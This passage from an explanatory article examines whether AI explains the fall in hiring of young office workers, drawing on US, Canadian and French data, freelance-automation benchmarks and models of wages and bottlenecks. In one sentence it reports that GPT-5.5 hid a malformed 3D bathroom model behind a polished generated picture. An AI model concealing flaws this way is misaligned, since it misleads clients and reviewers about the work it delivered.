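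Pay has changed little so far. Base salaries in exposed and less exposed jobs followed similar trends, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

### Other explanations

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed when the Stanford estimate stood at 16%. They suggested rising interest rates as one other possible cause. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms hire less when borrowing is expensive.

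Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and several other causes by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, a slightly different measure from the 19% shortfall. The figures below show how much worse employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did in the most exposed fifth, in percentage points, between November 2022 and June 2026.

| What the comparison allows for | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
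|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

**Interest rates** make little difference to the gap. Occupations that suffer most when rates rise, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, so higher rates should have narrowed the gap. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. However, the test's measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate the effect of rates on office work.

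Over-hiring by technology firms during the pandemic is another possible explanation, but it can't account for the whole fall. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms shrinks it only slightly. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and had returned to that level by November 2022. It has since fallen about 17 points below that level.

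**Remote work** may discourage firms from hiring beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent AI effect in data from online profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to the ADP data as closely as they could and still found a link with AI. Nobody has yet explained why the two datasets give different results.

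Allowing for education reduces the estimate most, by half or more. None of the four figures in the last two rows of the table is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The effects of AI and education are hard to separate because exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. If something else hurt recent graduates, such as poor teaching during the pandemic, the lower estimates are better. If AI replaces what universities teach, allowing for education removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. The gap also appears in jobs with few graduates, which counts against a purely educational cause.

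ADP's clients are also larger than the average US firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. In the Census Bureau's large household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024 was only 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ most for education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the bureau weights its survey explain some of the difference. But if young people are finding exposed jobs at small new firms, the ADP data would miss those jobs.

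A real slump in hiring young people for office jobs therefore seems likely, and AI is probably one cause. It could account for anything from a small part of the gap to nearly all of it.

### Canada, France and Ireland

Canadian data give the strongest reason to doubt that AI explains the fall in youth hiring. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. In November 2026 the agency reported no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, which points to a cause that affects the whole labour market.

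Other Canadian data fit that reading. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found that the slump since 2023 is worst among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. They attribute more than 89% of the recent rise in unemployment to weak hiring. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, teenagers lost jobs mostly in shops, hotels and restaurants, where chatbots can do little of the work.

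The Bank of Canada nevertheless found that people in exposed occupations have more trouble finding a new job than they used to, though they lose or leave jobs about as often as others. The gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. Both findings can be true if a general slump has hit young Canadians and exposed workers of all ages face an extra difficulty. The bank's researchers don't claim that AI alone caused that difficulty.

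French results look more like the American ones. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) is cautious about the cause, because few firms have used AI for long and some blame it for redundancies they wanted anyway. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, reported by Genre and Parpais, firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

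An Irish government report that Gizmodo quotes also found that firms had adjusted mainly through hiring and entry rather than by displacing existing workers. Researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the UK, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford.

### How much paid work AI agents finish

Whether the gap keeps growing depends partly on what AI agents can do unaided. The *Remote Labor Index*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures this using 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, including logos, sound effects, animated advertisements and floor plans. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few much larger projects raised the average to 29 hours and $633.

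The agent gets the client's brief and files and works alone. Three reviewers compare its result with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. On 10 November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report.

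The Center for AI Safety says the best score doubles every three months, and it did double about four times from October 2025 to November 2026. The trend can't last much longer, because two more doublings from 41.3% would take the score past 100%.

In the July results, the AI agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. The agents could do some work that takes people hours, such as digital art, but failed at some tasks that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

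An AI that succeeds on 41% of projects saves clients less than 41%, because they also pay for the failed attempts and for checking which results failed. Trying the AI first saves money only if the attempt and the check together cost less than the success rate times the freelancer's price. That limit is about $83 for a $200 project and about $261 for a $633 project, so clients with bigger projects have more reason to try. The July test allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, although newer models are cheaper.

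People still need to check AI work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older AI models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 covered up a malformed 3D model of a bathroom by delivering a good-looking picture from an image generator. A client could notice the flaw only by opening the 3D model.

The index also leaves out physical work, conversations with clients and work whose results take months to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the projects are well defined and self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do all the work of a profession.

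The research group Epoch AI tests AI on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it sets for employees. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, Hong (2026) tested six newer or rival models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

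An average of 82% means that the model earned 82% of the points on a marking scheme, not that it finished 82% of the tasks. An employee who gets a report that scores 82% still has to find and fix whatever is wrong or missing.

Workers may at least have some warning of automation. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. AI had improved gradually across most of them, with few sudden jumps in particular kinds of work.

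### When a cheaper service means more work

AI replaces people in some tasks, but it also makes the product cheaper, so customers may buy more of it and firms may need more people for the remaining tasks.

Suppose a service takes one hour of thinking and one hour of manual work, each costing $30, and sells at cost for $60. If AI does the thinking for $1, the price falls to $31 and each sale needs one hour of human work instead of two. A firm that sold 100 units a week would now have to sell 200 to use the same 200 hours of labour.

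Whether it can depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. If the elasticity *e* stays constant, sales grow by a factor of (60/31)^*e*. Sales double when

*e* = ln 2 / ln (60/31) ≈ 1.05.

| Elasticity | Weekly sales at $31 | Hours of human work at $30 an hour | Hourly wage that would keep all 200 hours in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 139 | 139 | $14 |
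| 1 | 194 | 194 | $29 |
| 1.05 | 200 | 200 | $30 |
| 2 | 375 | 375 | $41 |

The total doesn't show that, in every row, the people who did the thinking lose all 100 of their hours while the manual workers gain hours. The last column shows the wage if everyone who did the thinking moves into the manual work and nobody leaves the industry. With an elasticity of 0.5, the wage has to fall from $30 to $14 to make the service cheap enough for 200 sales. With an elasticity of 2, customers want more than 200 hours of work, and the wage rises to $41.

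Customer service probably belongs near the top of the table, since few people contact Klarna more often because its answers cost less to produce. Demand for software may be much more elastic, because many firms would commission programs they now find too expensive if prices fell. But employment of young software developers has fallen too, so higher demand has not yet made up for the tasks that AI took over, at least for beginners.

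Some evidence suggests new demand for freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance site Upwork, found that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies profit from that message, and larger projects don't show that the total amount of work grew.

### Bottleneck tasks

The hour of manual work in the example is a bottleneck task, as remote advice was for Waymo's cars during the power cut. An hour of labour produced half a unit of the service before the AI arrived and now produces one. If the AI's price fell from $1 to nothing, the service would get only 3% cheaper, and an hour of labour would still produce one unit.

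The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks weak links. In their model of economic growth, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so a firm can't make up for too little packing by doing more accounting. Output then depends mostly on the tasks that improve slowest. They conclude that automation will speed up growth, but only gradually.

Bottlenecks also make the last stages of automation matter most. Take a job with ten tasks of one hour each, and suppose AI does some of them for free:

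- With five tasks automated, one worker produces twice as much as before.
- With eight automated, five times as much.
- With nine automated, ten times as much.

Once the first eight tasks are automated, automating the ninth doubles output. So AI may do well in tests for years with modest effects on the economy, then change a job quickly once few human tasks are left. Epoch's results fit the early part of this pattern, because someone still has to do the part of the report that the model got wrong.

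Workers benefit when their task is the bottleneck. Manual workers now get $30 of the service's $31 price, whereas they got half of the price when it was $60. They keep this larger share only as long as nothing else can do their task.

### Wages once computing can do all essential work

Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed*, examines what happens when computers are technically able to do every valuable task. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. As computing power expands, firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work.

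His conclusion about wages follows from competition. If computers and robots can do the hour of manual work for $12, no customer who cares only about the result will pay a person more than that. The wage therefore moves towards the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. It stays above zero as long as computing has other valuable uses.

Workers aren't necessarily poorer if their wage falls from $30 to $12 an hour. At $30, an hour's wage bought half a unit of the service, which cost $60. If the thinking still costs $1, the service now costs $13 with an hour of labour at $12, so an hour's wage buys 0.92 of a unit. But computing doesn't make everything cheaper. A tenant whose rent is $1,500 a month has to work 50 hours to pay it at $30 an hour, and 125 hours at $12.

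In this model, labour's share of income falls towards zero even if wages don't fall. If an economy had 99 times the computing power needed to reproduce everyone's work, workers would earn about 1% of all income, and the owners of the computers would get the rest. People would then have lost most of the influence they have because their work is needed.

The argument depends on computing becoming abundant and on customers not caring who does the work. Many people would pay extra for a human carer or a live musician, and computing can't lower that premium. The model has no timeline for these changes. AI agents can do 41% of self-contained freelance projects but no whole job on Epoch's list, so many bottlenecks remain.

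### What agents would hire people to do

An AI agent that hires people can already do the thinking in the example cheaply, so it pays people for what it can't do itself. On a computer, there is less and less that it can't do. Logos, short reports and data searches are among the work that AI already does best in the Remote Labor Index. Most postings on RentAHuman in February 2026 allowed remote work, and agents will have less reason to post such tasks unless they need a person's account, identity or opinion.

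Four kinds of work should hold up better:

- **Physical work in a particular place**, such as restocking Luna's shelves or opening a returned parcel.
- **Licensed work**, such as an electrician's or a notary's.
- **Taking legal responsibility**, as the administrator of an Argentine automated company would.
- **Judging AI's output**, because AI judges still miss faults that a professional would see.

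More demand for this work doesn't always raise pay. A former bookkeeper can learn to pack boxes in a few days, so people who lose office work will compete for packing jobs and keep the wage down. Electricians train for years, so extra demand raises their pay for much longer. The number of applicants per job on RentAHuman illustrates how competition holds down pay when nearly anyone can do a task.

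Judging AI's output pays well but may employ few people, because one expert can check the work of many agents. Experts usually learned to spot faults by doing the work as beginners, and firms have stopped filling those beginner jobs. If that continues, checkers will become scarce and expensive in about ten years, unless AI can do the checking by then.

The new demand may also be smaller than it looks. Agents might make it so cheap to run a business that 1,000 new mug shops open online, but total packing hours would rise only if people bought more mugs. If the new shops mostly take customers from Ana, her packers lose the hours that the new shops' packers gain.

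### What robots would change

Robots would let AI agents get physical work done without relying on people. According to thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic has shown Claude Fable 5.2 controlling robots that unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube. The model also beat most specialised systems on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Unpacking a box of unfamiliar stock in a crowded shop is much harder, and nobody has published a comparable test of ordinary shop or warehouse work done for paying customers.

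Cost would decide which jobs robots replace first. Suppose a robot costs $60,000, lasts three years, costs $2 an hour to run and works half as fast as a person. In a warehouse that uses it 6,000 hours a year, the robot does an hour's worth of human work for about $11. At 2,000 hours a year that rises to $24, and in a small shop that uses it for 500 hours, to $84. If people earn $30 an hour, the warehouse would replace its packers long before a shop replaced an attendant who also answers questions and watches the door.

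Odd errands in different places would therefore be among the last physical jobs that robots take. People who run errands would still be affected earlier, because former packers would apply for the same errands. The protection would also weaken if agents could rent robots by the hour, because one robot could then serve up to twelve small shops and its cost would fall towards the warehouse figure.
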